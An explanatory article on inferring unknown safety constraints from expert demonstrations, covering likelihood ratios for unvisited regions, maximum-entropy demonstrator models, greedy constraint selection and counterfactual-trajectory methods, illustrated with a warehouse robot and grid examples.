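# Absence of demonstrations as evidence that states or actions are forbidden

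## What can a learner conclude from where a demonstrator never goes?

Constraint inference uses recordings of people who already obey a set of rules to work out what those rules forbid. It is a branch of learning from demonstration, in which a machine learns a task by observing a competent performer. Researchers in control engineering call their approach inverse optimal control, and they usually start from known equations for how a system moves. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), which comes from machine learning, compares the demonstrations with the behavior of a learner that only maximizes reward. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, cite driving and warehouse work as settings where machines must respect rules that engineers find hard to write by hand. Other rules go unwritten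 because they seem too obvious to mention. Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break the plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

Suppose a delivery robot will carry parcels across a warehouse with six aisles. Before its first trip, it records people making the same crossing two hundred times. They walk through aisles 1, 3 and 6, and nobody ever enters aisle 4. The supervisor may have closed aisle 4 because a rack there is damaged, or it may be an ordinary aisle that nobody needed. The recordings could be identical in both cases, so the robot needs some other knowledge or assumption to tell them apart.

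### The demonstrator's problem

Most work on the subject describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process, in which the demonstrator chooses an action at each step. A state *s* is the situation at one moment, such as a worker's position and load. An action *a* is something the worker can do there, such as step forward. Transitions give the probability of each next state after each action. The reward is a numerical score for each step. For example, a worker in a hurry might lose one point per metre walked. The learner assumes that the demonstrator tries to maximize the total reward. (Control engineers usually write this as minimizing a cost.) A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and a demonstration is a recorded trajectory of someone who does the task while obeying the unknown rules.

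The learner also needs a nominal model, which describes what people would do if there were no unknown rules. It contains the states, actions, transitions and reward, but none of the constraints still to be found. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways to get one. The first is to use a broad, generic model. Their model of "a car" allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s², although a particular car may face a 100 km/h speed limit and have an engine that limits it to 4 m/s². The second is to use a baseline model, which describes a system before something changed. For one experiment, they estimated a nominal reward from people walking across an empty floor, then used the paths of 16 volunteers around an obstacle to infer where the obstacle was.

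### What a constraint is

Scobee and Sastry define a constraint as a set *C* of state-action pairs, none of which may occur in a trajectory. A state constraint forbids every pair with a given state, so a patch of floor in aisle 4 might be off limits whatever a worker does there. An action constraint forbids a given action in every state, such as reversing with a loaded cart anywhere in the building. A feature constraint forbids all pairs that share some measurable property, such as being within a metre of a moving forklift. An obedient worker will also stay out of a one-way corridor that leads only into a closed aisle, so the area people avoid can be larger than the area the rules forbid.

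A constraint of this sort is hard, meaning that it allows no visits. A cumulative constraint gives each state-action pair a cost and caps the total. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, illustrate the difference with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". As a hard constraint, the rule applies to every run, whereas a cumulative constraint of the kind they study limits only the average over runs, so a single run may use four units.

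*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) writes the expected total cost as the sum of μ(*s*, *a*) × *c*(*s*, *a*) over all state-action pairs, where *c* is the cost of a pair and μ is how often the demonstrator visits it, with later visits counting for less. Only μ depends on behavior, so whether demonstrators stay under a cap on this cost depends on how often they visit each pair. Suppose, ignoring the discount, that each passage through aisle 4 costs one unit and the cap is an average of 0.1 units per crossing. Workers who use the aisle on 5% of crossings comply and workers who use it on 20% do not, yet one recorded passage looks the same in both groups. A visit therefore doesn't show that regular use is allowed, nor does an absence of visits show that the aisle is closed. A learner can conclude more from how far use falls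 short of the nominal model's prediction. If the model predicts aisle 4 on 40% of crossings and people take it on 10%, something is deterring them.

### Why not a penalty in the reward?

A learner could use a penalty, a negative reward, instead of a constraint to explain why a demonstrator never enters an aisle. A hard constraint rules out the aisle whatever the reward for entering it, but a penalty may be too small to keep the learner out when the task changes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The best route earns 10 but crosses a forbidden state, the next best earns 9, and the expert always takes the second. A penalty of 1.5 on the forbidden state reproduces this choice, since 8.5 is less than 9. If the permitted route earns only 8 in a new task, the learner takes the forbidden route, which still earns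 8.5 after the penalty.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed the same failure in four small simulated grids. When they raised the reward at the goal and made movement less predictable, the learned penalties led to unsafe behavior, while the learned constraints kept violations near zero. However, learning constraints takes more data. The bound on the number of samples is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on future reward, which is a factor of 100 at γ = 0.9. The case for constraints is also weaker when the limits are cumulative. Yue and colleagues find that a learned cost function then no longer guarantees safety after a transfer, though it still works better than a penalty when the reward changes. Lindner and colleagues prove that a single shared penalty may be unable to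 explain two tasks performed under the same limits. Kim and colleagues reply that a method may rescale the penalty for each task.

All of this assumes that the old and new tasks share the rule, which they often do. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a speed limit, which applies to every vehicle. It also reports a test in which constraints learned from a simulated four-legged robot carried over to a differently built robot with a different reward.

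### Visits and missing visits

If demonstrators never break a hard rule, a single visit to a place is enough to rule out a general ban on it. For example, a worker who walks through aisle 3 shows that no hard rule closes that aisle to everyone. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) use this inference in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, where they divide the space into cells and mark every cell on a demonstration as permitted.

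From the visits alone, a learner can show that a rule would be too strict, but not that any rule exists. The two hundred warehouse recordings could have been made with no rules at all, because people who may go anywhere can still happen to go only where these people went. They could also have been made if every unvisited spot were forbidden. Kim and colleagues note that if two constraints differ only at states the expert never visits, it is unclear how to break the tie.

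Even a visit shows only that the state-action pairs that occurred are allowed. A worker who walks through aisle 3 empty-handed does not show that a loaded cart may follow. What a visit shows also depends on how the learner describes the state. Liu and colleagues discuss cars merging on a highway, where a gap that is acceptable in slow, dense traffic and good weather is too small at high speed or in bad weather. If the learner's states leave out the weather, a merge in good weather will seem to show that the same gap is acceptable in a storm.

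The asymmetry also depends entirely on the demonstrators obeying the constraints. Scobee and Sastry require that no demonstration violate the constraint being inferred, and warn that otherwise the learner may infer a less restrictive set of constraints. If one worker cut through aisle 4 to save time, the learner would drop a real prohibition from its candidates, and the other 199 crossings could not restore it.

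### Four explanations of an empty region

A region with no demonstrations may be forbidden, unattractive for the task, unreachable, or missed by chance. The damaged rack in aisle 4 is an example of the first explanation, since people would like to cut through but have to walk around.

The second explanation is that the aisle is open but leads away from the packing station, so nobody in a hurry would choose it. Having no reason to go somewhere can hide a real rule against going there. Scobee and Sastry tested their method on a nine-by-nine grid, with the start in the bottom-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. The true rules forbade the diagonal move up and to the left. None of the hundred demonstrations contained that move, but the method did not list it as forbidden, because someone heading right would almost never make it even if it were allowed.

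Workers may also avoid the aisle because it is behind a roller door that none of them can open. Scobee and Sastry count this as a constraint too, since their definition covers whatever is "infeasible or prohibited" in the real system. Similarly, recorded driving may lack high speeds because the engine is weak or because there is a speed limit. The difference hardly matters for predicting the same driver in the same car. It matters a lot for a robot low enough to roll under the door, because the robot can't infer from a physical obstacle to people whether it is allowed to enter.

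Finally, aisle 4 might be open, reachable and reasonably convenient, but workers might not have used it while they were being recorded. If each crossing independently has a one-in-fifty chance of using aisle 4, a record of twenty crossings will not include it about two times in three.

If the robot is given a new errand, to fetch a parcel from aisle 4, what it should do depends on which explanation is correct. It should enter the aisle if people avoided it only because it was inconvenient, but stay out if the rack is about to fall.

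### What the demonstrations leave open

A learner considers only the constraints it can represent, which make up its hypothesis class. Those consistent with the demonstrations form the version space. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) uses the version space to sort states into three groups. A state is guaranteed safe if every constraint in the version space permits it, guaranteed unsafe if every one forbids it, and undetermined ("unsure" in the paper) if some permit it and others forbid it. To test a state, the method assumes that the state is forbidden and checks whether any constraint in the hypothesis class still fits the demonstrations. If none does, the state is guaranteed safe. Likewise, if no constraint fits when the state is assumed to be permitted, the state is guaranteed unsafe.

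Suppose the robot knows that any closed aisles in the warehouse are blocked by a single barrier spanning two or more neighboring aisles. People have walked through aisles 1, 3 and 6, so either nothing is closed or aisles 4 and 5 are closed together. The robot can conclude that aisles 1, 3 and 6 are safe. Aisle 2 is also safe, even though nobody has walked through it, because any barrier across it would also have blocked aisle 1 or aisle 3. The robot can't tell whether aisles 4 and 5 are open.

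More crossings through the other aisles could never make aisle 4 guaranteed unsafe, because any record of where people walked is consistent with no aisle being closed. To rule out that hypothesis, the learner needs a different kind of information. Chou and colleagues get it from the demonstrator's goal, by looking for easier routes that a demonstrator who wanted to save effort left unused. If the robot learned in a similar way that at least one aisle is closed, 4 and 5 would both become guaranteed unsafe. That guarantee depends on the assumption about barriers, though. If a barrier could close a single aisle, the same fact would leave 2, 4 and 5 all undetermined, because the robot would know only that at least one of them is closed, not which.

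Until a robot learns more about undetermined regions, it has to act as if they are either forbidden or allowed. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes how learners can go wrong either way. Some avoid everything outside the demonstrations, and others head for possibly unsafe places because the expected reward there is high.

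The three labels also don't show how strong the evidence is. Aisle 4 is undetermined after either five or two hundred crossings, although two hundred without a single visit are much harder to explain by chance if the aisle would have been a convenient way through. Measuring that difference requires a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the demonstrations are if the region is forbidden than if it is permitted.

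## How strongly does an unvisited region suggest a prohibition?

The strength of the evidence depends mainly on how often demonstrators would have entered the region if nothing had stopped them. To calculate this, a learner needs a model that assigns a probability to every route a demonstrator could take, including routes nobody took.

### A demonstrator who usually chooses well

Scobee and Sastry use the maximum-entropy model, which earlier researchers developed for learning rewards. The model treats the demonstrator as noisily rational, so better routes are more likely but worse ones still occur. If *R*(ξ) is the total reward of a trajectory ξ, its probability is

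P(ξ) = exp(*R*(ξ)) / *Z*

exp(*x*) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*, and *Z* is the sum of exp(*R*) over all trajectories that the nominal model allows, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The name comes from entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. This distribution is the most spread out of all those with the same average reward, so using it requires as few assumptions as possible about how people choose.

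Suppose a worker can cross the warehouse only through aisle 3, for a reward of −2, or aisle 4, for a reward of −3. The exponentials of these rewards are 0.135 and 0.050, which sum to 0.185. The model therefore predicts aisle 3 on 73% of crossings and aisle 4 on 27%.

The full version multiplies the reward by a number β, which describes how closely the demonstrator sticks to the goal. The demonstrator chooses routes at random when β = 0 and almost always takes the best one when β is large. Scobee and Sastry leave β out of their formulas by assuming the reward is already on the right scale.

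### From missing visits to a likelihood ratio

The nominal visit probability *p* of a region is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that enter it. For aisle 4 in the example, *p* is 0.27.

If a rule forbids the region, those trajectories drop to probability zero. The others keep their exponentials, but the sum that divides them now includes only the trajectories that avoid the region. These made up a share 1 − *p* of the old sum *Z*, so the new sum is (1 − *p*)*Z*. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) derive this relation in the same way in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*. Dividing by this smaller sum makes every trajectory that avoids the region 1/(1 − *p*) times as probable as before. When aisle 4 closes, for example, the chance of a crossing through aisle 3 rises from 73% to 100%, a factor of 1.37.

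If the demonstrators make *N* independent runs and all of them avoid the region, each run contributes the same factor, and the likelihood ratio is

1 / (1 − *p*)^*N*

The rewards of the recorded routes cancel out, so it doesn't matter which other aisles people used, as long as nobody used aisle 4.

With *p* = 0.3, ten runs without a visit give a ratio of about 35. With *p* = 0.01, they give about 1.1, which is hardly any evidence. If *p* = 0, the ratio is exactly 1 for any number of runs, since people would have stayed away whether or not a rule existed. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is strictly true only in this last case, though it is nearly true whenever *p* is small and the runs are few.

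If runs have different starts or goals, each has its own visit probability, and the ratio is the product of their separate factors. A trip that would never go near aisle 4 contributes a factor of 1, while a trip from one end of the aisle to the other might have *p* = 0.9 and contribute a factor of 10. Two of these end-to-end trips give stronger evidence than four hundred trips with *p* = 0.01. This is a reason to choose demonstrations deliberately. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) is to request the demonstrations that should most reduce uncertainty about the constraint.

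A recording can also carry more information if it shows how other agents react. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) presents a method for inferring the constraints on a robot from recordings of the robot working with a demonstrator. In tests with two robot arms on mobile bases, the error in the inferred constraints fell from 0.190 with one demonstration to 0.009 with eight, on a scale where 0 means every constraint is right. For two arms on fixed bases, the error was roughly half as large when the method used the demonstrator's movements as well as the constrained robot's.

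The derivation assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. On a slippery floor, a worker can choose a direction but not a whole trajectory, and the exponential formula would attribute luck to choice. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry correct this in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) by letting each choice depend only on what has happened so far. They compute a factor *F* for each candidate constraint, working backward from the end of the task. *F* replaces 1 − *p*, so the constraint with the smallest *F* makes the demonstrations most likely.

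### From a ratio to a probability

A ratio of 35 does not mean that a prohibition is 35 times as probable as no prohibition. It means that the odds are 35 times what they were before anyone watched. If one region in a hundred is forbidden, the odds start at 1 to 99. Ten runs with *p* = 0.3 raise them to about 35 to 99, which is a probability of 26%. After twenty runs the ratio is about 1,250 and the probability is 93%. In general, if the prior probability of a prohibition is π, the probability after *N* runs without a visit is

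π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − *p*)^*N*)

The table uses a prior of 1 in 100 throughout.

| Visit probability *p* | Ratio after 10 runs | Ratio after 20 runs | Probability of a prohibition after 10 runs | After 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 0.3 | 35 | 1,253 | 26% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | about 1 million | 91% | 99.99% |

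With this prior, a prohibition becomes more likely than not after 13 runs if *p* = 0.3 and after 458 if *p* = 0.01. A higher prior also makes a prohibition more probable. In a warehouse where one aisle in four is closed on a typical day, the same ten runs with *p* = 0.3 would make a closure 92% probable instead of 26%.

Stocking and colleagues use Bayes' rule in this way to estimate how confident a learner should be in a constraint it has found. They assume that there is at most one constraint and that any constraint that exists is the one their method ranks first. Allowing for several constraints would mean comparing many combinations, which they say quickly becomes too much to compute. In *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar aim for a full probability distribution over constraints, and their method can also use fragments of trajectories.

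Picking the region after seeing the data makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a floor has fifty permitted patches, and people cross each one on a fifth of their runs. Ten runs will miss about five patches by chance, and each of those will have a likelihood ratio of about 9 in favor of a prohibition. These ratios are misleading only if the learner ignores how many patches it checked. If it expects about one forbidden patch in fifty, the odds against any particular patch being forbidden start at 49 to 1, and a ratio of 9 only reduces them to about 5 to 1.

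### Why an unrestricted learner forbids everything it has not seen

A learner could skip the prior and choose the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely. This goes wrong if the learner can forbid any set of regions. Forbidding another unvisited region rules out none of the demonstrations, so their likelihood cannot fall. It usually rises, because the new rule eliminates routes that people could have taken but did not, and the probability of those routes passes to the ones that remain.

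For example, suppose the nominal model sends 2% of crossings through aisle 2, 30% through aisle 4 and 5% through aisle 5, and none of the twenty recorded crossings uses these aisles. Compared with no closures, the recordings are about 1,250 times as likely if only aisle 4 is closed and about 10,300 times as likely if all three are closed. Closing aisles 2 and 5 as well therefore improves the fit by a factor of about eight, even though there is no particular reason to think they are closed.

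Scobee and Sastry point out that if any set of state-action pairs can be a candidate constraint, the best-fitting constraint always forbids every pair missing from the demonstrations. It would forbid stepping on a floor tile in the middle of aisle 3 just because no demonstrator happened to step there.

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry find the same tendency when outcomes are uncertain and constraints tolerate some risk. Such a constraint allows an action only if the chance that it leads into a given state is below a limit. They prove that lowering the limit never makes the demonstrations less likely as long as it still permits them, so the learner should pick the lowest limit that does. If a driver never took more than a 3% risk of touching the curb, the learner would infer a 3% limit, even if the real rule allowed 10%.

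A prior that treats prohibitions as rare would discourage the learner from inferring extra ones. If each aisle has an independent 1 in 100 chance of being closed, adding two closed aisles to a hypothesis divides its prior probability by nearly 10,000 and multiplies the likelihood by only eight. Scobee and Sastry instead use a uniform prior over the constraints in the hypothesis class, so the choice among them depends only on the likelihood. They consider limiting the class to a library of plausible constraints, or subtracting a penalty for size. With a size penalty, the learner would still have to compare every combination, and 81 grid cells alone have about 2 × 10²⁴ subsets.

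### One constraint at a time

The solution is to consider only the smallest constraints, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature. Which of these types a learner may use also has a large effect on what it forbids. The method starts by assuming there are no unknown constraints, then repeats three steps.

Scobee and Sastry's method first computes the probability *p* that a run under the current model includes each candidate at least once. The likelihood ratio needs this probability, whereas a standard calculation gives the expected number of visits, which counts a worker who passes the same spot three times in one run three times. As it steps forward through time, the method tracks how likely the demonstrator is to be in each state, and how likely the demonstrator is to be there having already used each candidate. Only runs that have not yet used a candidate can add to its total.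 A single pass gives *p* for all the states, actions and features, so the method can compare them directly.

Next it discards every candidate that appears in a demonstration and adds the remaining one with the highest *p*. Then it recalculates, because people who can no longer use aisle 4 must go somewhere else. If the model now predicts that more of them will use aisle 5, the absence of visits there becomes more surprising.

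Picking the best single constraint at each step may not give the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry put a limit on the shortfall. After *i* steps, the chosen constraints rule out at least 1 − ((*i* − 1)/*i*)^*i* of the probability that the best possible set of *i* candidates would rule out. This is 75% after two steps and never falls below about 63%. The guarantee concerns only how well the constraints fit the demonstrations, so the constraints may still not be real.

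Since almost any added constraint improves the fit, the method also needs a stopping rule. Scobee and Sastry use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly the model's distribution *M* predicts draws from the recorded distribution *D*. It is the sum over trajectories ξ of *D*(ξ) × log(*D*(ξ)/*M*(ξ)), and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The method stops when the next constraint would reduce the divergence by no more than a set threshold, which is 0.1 in their main experiments.

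A new constraint multiplies the probability of every demonstration by 1/(1 − *p*), so it reduces the divergence by −log(1 − *p*). With natural logarithms, the threshold reduction of 0.1 corresponds to *p* = 0.095. The method therefore forbids an unused item if it would appear in more than about one run in ten under the current model.

Scobee and Sastry chose the KL divergence because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations, but the strength of the evidence does. At the threshold, the likelihood ratio is only 2.7 with ten runs and about 22,000 with a hundred. The rule therefore accepts very weak evidence when demonstrations are few. It can also reject fairly strong evidence when they are many, since an item with *p* = 0.05 that is absent from a hundred runs has a ratio of about 170 but is still below the threshold. If the rule instead required a ratio of 100, *p* would have to be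 above 0.37 with ten runs and above 0.045 with a hundred.

### How well it works on grids and with people

On the nine-by-nine grid, shorter paths had higher rewards and the simulated demonstrators could move in eight directions. With a hundred demonstrations and the threshold at 0.1, the method inferred a forbidden feature, then a forbidden action, then forbidden states, and all of these prohibitions were real. It missed the ban on the diagonal move up and to the left because its *p* was too low to pass the threshold.

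Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging ten trials at each setting. A larger share of the inferred constraints were false when the threshold was lower or there were fewer demonstrations. With a very low threshold and fewer than ten demonstrations, the inferred constraints could match the demonstrations very closely even though many of the constraints were false, so a close match is poor evidence that the constraints are right.

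In the test with 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, the candidate states were one-foot squares of floor. The method detected an obstacle in the middle of the room but marked only some of the squares it covered. Once those were marked, the model predicted that people wouldn't reach the rest, so the lack of visits there was no longer evidence that those squares were forbidden too. The method also marked three squares that were not part of the obstacle. A lower threshold might have filled in the missing squares, but it would have risked marking more squares incorrectly.

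McPherson and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a hundred simulated demonstrations on a grid where each move had a 10% chance of going astray. The first five constraints their method added were real, although the improvement in fit began to level off after the fourth. The sixth was false and lay at the edge of the area the demonstrators had used. Other real constraints lay farther out, where the model predicted few visits, so their absence was weak evidence of a prohibition.

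Stocking and colleagues adapted the approach to continuous motion by dividing the possible states into cells. On a simulated pendulum with a hundred candidate cells, the true constraint was usually among the five most likely after nine demonstrations. They recommend candidates of equal size, because more of the routes people could have taken pass through a larger region, which therefore tends to have a higher *p*. A learner that compares a whole aisle with a single tile will favor the aisle just because it is larger. They hope to use the method on people with lower back pain, whose movements may avoid painful positions that a doctor cannot easily identify.

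Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021) object in *How To Not Drive* that the original method only works for discrete states and actions in an unchanging environment with a fixed start and goal. Stocking and colleagues' pendulum runs begin and end at random states, which shows that the underlying calculation does not need a fixed start and goal. Moving traffic is harder to handle, because the learner would need a visit probability for each arrangement of cars.

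### When the visit probability is wrong

All these results depend on *p*, which the learner has to get from its nominal model because nobody enters a forbidden region in the demonstrations. Suppose that model puts *p* at 0.3 for aisle 4, but workers dislike the aisle's rough floor and would use it on only 2% of crossings even if it were allowed. After twenty crossings without a visit, the learner calculates a ratio of about 1,250, when the true ratio is 1.5. With a prior of 1 in 100, it assigns a probability of 93% to a prohibition when it should assign about 1.5%. More recordings make this worse at first, because the mistaken ratio grows by a factor of 1.43 with each crossing and the true one by only 1.02.

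Misjudging how carefully people choose can distort the inference as much as misjudging what they want. In the example with two routes, aisle 4 is worse than aisle 3 by one point. If people choose at random (β = 0), they use aisle 4 half the time when it is allowed, so ten crossings without a visit give a ratio of 1,024 in favor of a prohibition. At β = 1 the ratio is 23. At β = 5 it is only 1.07, because careful workers would almost never take the worse route even if it were allowed. If aisle 4 were the better route, the probability *p* of using it would rise with β instead, and in the limit an unused aisle 4 would prove that something is forbidden.

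The exponential model also has a systematic fault. In *LESS is More* (2020), Bobu, Scobee and colleagues note that it counts every route as a separate option, even if several are nearly the same. They asked people online to choose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group saw the same map with two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there. The exponential model predicted that the share going left would drop to 23%, but 41% of the 37 people in this group went left.

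Errors of this size compound when the learner multiplies them over many runs. If ten people all avoided the left side, the model's prediction would give a likelihood ratio of about 14, while the observed share would give about 200. If they all avoided the right side, the model's prediction would give about 2.4 million and the observed share about 7,500. The model exaggerates the evidence that wide areas with many similar paths are forbidden, and understates the evidence that narrow passages are. Bobu and colleagues propose reducing each route's weight according to how many similar routes exist. Their version predicted 47.5% for the second group, which was closer to what people did.

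A learner could try to avoid these problems by inferring the reward and the constraints together. But as Liu and colleagues explain, many combinations of the two can account for the same demonstrations, so most methods take the reward as known.

The learner can at least check its model in the places people do go. If it predicts that 40% of crossings use aisle 1 and only 10% do, its prediction for aisle 4 deserves little trust. Stocking and colleagues similarly compare the predicted and observed shares of runs that enter each of the hundred cells of their pendulum. A baseline model is even better, because the learner can estimate *p* by counting how often workers used aisle 4 before the rule existed.

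### Runs that are not independent

The exponent *N* is the number of separate decisions, which may be smaller than the number of recordings. If twenty workers cross in a line behind a foreman, only the foreman chose the route. With *p* = 0.3, the ratio is 1/0.7, or about 1.4, rather than 1,250. Four groups of five, each with its own leader, would give a ratio of about 4.

Even when people make every choice for themselves, their choices may not be independent evidence, because people differ in what they want. Suppose half of all workers would use an open aisle 4 on 60% of their crossings and the other half would never use it. The average is 30%, as before. If twenty randomly chosen workers make one crossing each, the ratio is still about 1,250. If one worker makes all twenty, it is only about 2, because there was an even chance of recording someone who never uses the aisle. If ten workers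 cross twice each, the ratio is about 230.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, criticize existing methods for assuming that all demonstrators have the same objectives. Their method infers each demonstrator's preferences along with the constraints all demonstrators share. A learner that knows, for example, which workers like to cut through aisle 4 when it is open can give more weight to their absence from the aisle and ignore the absence of other workers.

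### Demonstrators who sometimes break the rule

A single visit to a region reduces the likelihood of a hard constraint there to zero, which is too strict if demonstrators sometimes violate constraints by accident or to save time.

A more forgiving model says that people still enter a forbidden region with some small probability *q* on each run. If *k* of the *N* runs enter it, the likelihood ratio becomes

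(*q*/*p*)^*k* × ((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))^(*N* − *k*)

With *q* = 0.01, *p* = 0.3 and twenty runs, the ratio is about 1,000 if there are no visits, somewhat less than the 1,250 under the hard rule. One visit reduces it to about 24, which is still reasonable evidence that the region is forbidden. A second visit reduces it to about 0.6, which slightly favors no prohibition.

At *q* = 0.1, the ratio is only about 150 with no visits, but it is still about 40 after one visit and 10 after two. A larger *q* makes a perfect record weaker evidence of a rule, but it also makes the learner harder to mislead by a few violations. If *q* is as large as *p*, a rule doesn't change how often people enter, so no number of runs can reveal it.

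A penalty in the reward has much the same effect as *q*. In the exponential model, a single penalty of 3.75 points for entering the region lowers the chance of a visit from 0.3 to 0.01. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) extends Scobee and Sastry's approach to such penalties. The method adjusts the penalties until the model's expected visits match the recorded ones, then converts each penalty into a probability that the item is forbidden. On the same nine-by-nine grid, with a cutoff of 0.6, it did better than the original method when there were few demonstrations and about as well when there were more.

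Glazier and colleagues also tested random grids where 10% of moves sent the simulated demonstrator in a random direction. Their method rarely added a nonexistent constraint. But the penalty was 50 points for a violation and only about 4 for an ordinary step, so most of the violations were probably accidents. The result is less informative about demonstrators who break a rule because they gain from it.

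Another way to handle violations is to ask people how good the demonstrations are. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) have users rank groups of demonstrations, so they don't have to compare every pair. In their experiments, the learner inferred constraints of different severity more accurately than earlier methods did. In the warehouse, a supervisor could put the crossings that cut through aisle 4 in a lower-ranked group, and the learner would treat them as evidence for the closure instead of against it.

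## When does an unused better route prove that something is forbidden?

If demonstrators always take the best route the rules allow, an unused better route proves that something on it is forbidden. Suppose a worker crosses the warehouse through aisle 3 in 50 seconds, although going through aisle 4 would take only 40. If the worker cares only about time and never overlooks a faster permitted route, something on the route through aisle 4 must be forbidden. A single crossing is enough to show this, because the worker would never use aisle 3 if the faster route were permitted. The likelihood ratio in favor of a prohibition is therefore infinite.

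Chou and colleagues turned this argument into an algorithm in 2018. It takes as input where each run starts and ends, how the system moves, the limits on its controls and the cost that the demonstrator minimizes. From these it computes counterfactual trajectories, which are runs that the demonstrator could have made but did not. If a counterfactual trajectory has a lower cost than the demonstration and satisfies every known constraint, it must violate an unknown one, because otherwise the demonstration would not have been optimal.

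### From a cheaper route to a forbidden cell

The learner first needs a supply of trajectories that are better than the demonstration. Chou and colleagues find them by hit-and-run sampling, which treats each trajectory, a list of numbers, as a point in a space with many dimensions. Starting from the demonstration, the algorithm picks a random direction and moves a random distance along it, staying within the set of trajectories that are both better than the demonstration and physically possible. It records the new trajectory and repeats. If it runs long enough, its samples spread evenly over the whole set. For a point moving around a U-shaped obstacle, the researchers drew 300,000 trajectories in about 12 minutes on a laptop. For a simulated car, which cannot move sideways, drawing 10,000 took two hours.

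Next, the learner divides the space into cells and gives each cell *z* an unknown value *O*(*z*), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. The data impose two kinds of condition:

- the values of the cells on each demonstration add up to 0
- the values of the cells on each cheaper trajectory add up to at least 1

An integer-programming solver, which searches for whole-number solutions, can find a set of forbidden cells that meets all the conditions. There are usually many such sets, so finding one doesn't prove that its cells are forbidden. The learner therefore sets each unvisited cell to 0 (safe) in turn and checks whether any solution remains. If none does, the cell must be unsafe. This takes one solver run per unvisited cell, far less work than listing every possible set.

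A learner may infer very little from an unused better route if the route is long. If the route through aisle 4 crosses five cells that no demonstration visited, there are 32 ways to label those cells as permitted or forbidden, and the learner can rule out only the one in which all five are permitted. If the route crossed only one unvisited cell, that cell would have to be forbidden, and the learner could rule out half of the possible labelings.

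The algorithm finds such trajectories by holding most of a demonstration fixed. Suppose a worker in aisle 3 steps around one floor tile and then returns to the middle of the aisle. Moving a single waypoint of the recorded path onto the tile makes the path shorter. The worker visited every other point on the new path, so the tile must be forbidden. The learner can work with short segments of a demonstration like this as long as costs add up along the route, as distance and time do, because a saving in one segment is then a saving for the whole route.

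### A worked example on a grid

Chou and colleagues illustrate the argument on a five-by-five grid, where an agent can move in eight directions and minimizes the distance it travels. The forbidden cells form a U, which is the middle three-by-three block without its top-middle cell. That cell and the sixteen cells surrounding the block are permitted. Before any demonstrations, each of the 25 cells could be permitted or forbidden, so there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible forbidden sets.

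| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the visits | Sets that also fit the cheaper trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, the agent has visited all seventeen permitted cells. The eight unvisited cells are exactly the U, but a learner that uses only the visits still has 2⁸ = 256 possible forbidden sets. A learner that also uses the better routes the agent did not take has only 3. This further reduction comes entirely from the first two demonstrations. The third and fourth each divide both learners' counts by four, because each visits two new cells.

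The learner can prove that six of the eight cells are forbidden. One is the cell at the top of the U's left arm. An agent leaving the pocket on that side takes two diagonal steps over the arm, a distance of about 2.8, although the straight path through that cell has a length of only 2. The cell is the only unvisited one on the shorter path, so it must be forbidden.

The two remaining cells are the center of the grid and the cell directly below it. The center's only permitted neighbor is the pocket, so any route through the center also crosses another forbidden cell. If that other cell is one of the six, it already explains why nobody used the route, so the learner finds out nothing about the center. The only route that avoids the six runs straight down from the pocket through both remaining cells. Because nobody used it, the learner can conclude that at least one of those two cells is forbidden.

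The learner also can't isolate the lower cell. An agent could step into it from the bottom row and back out, but walking straight along the row is shorter. So either the center is forbidden, the cell below it is, or both are. More demonstrations would not help, because no choice of start and goal gives a shorter path through just one of the two cells.

### Why only the edge of a region can be proved forbidden

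The center of the grid is an example of a general limit. Let Δ*x* be the farthest the system can move in one time step. Chou and colleagues prove that every state the learner can show to be forbidden lies within Δ*x* of the forbidden region's boundary. To conclude that one state on a better trajectory is forbidden, the learner must know that all the others on it are permitted. These include the states just before and after it, which are at most Δ*x* away, so the boundary must be within Δ*x* too.

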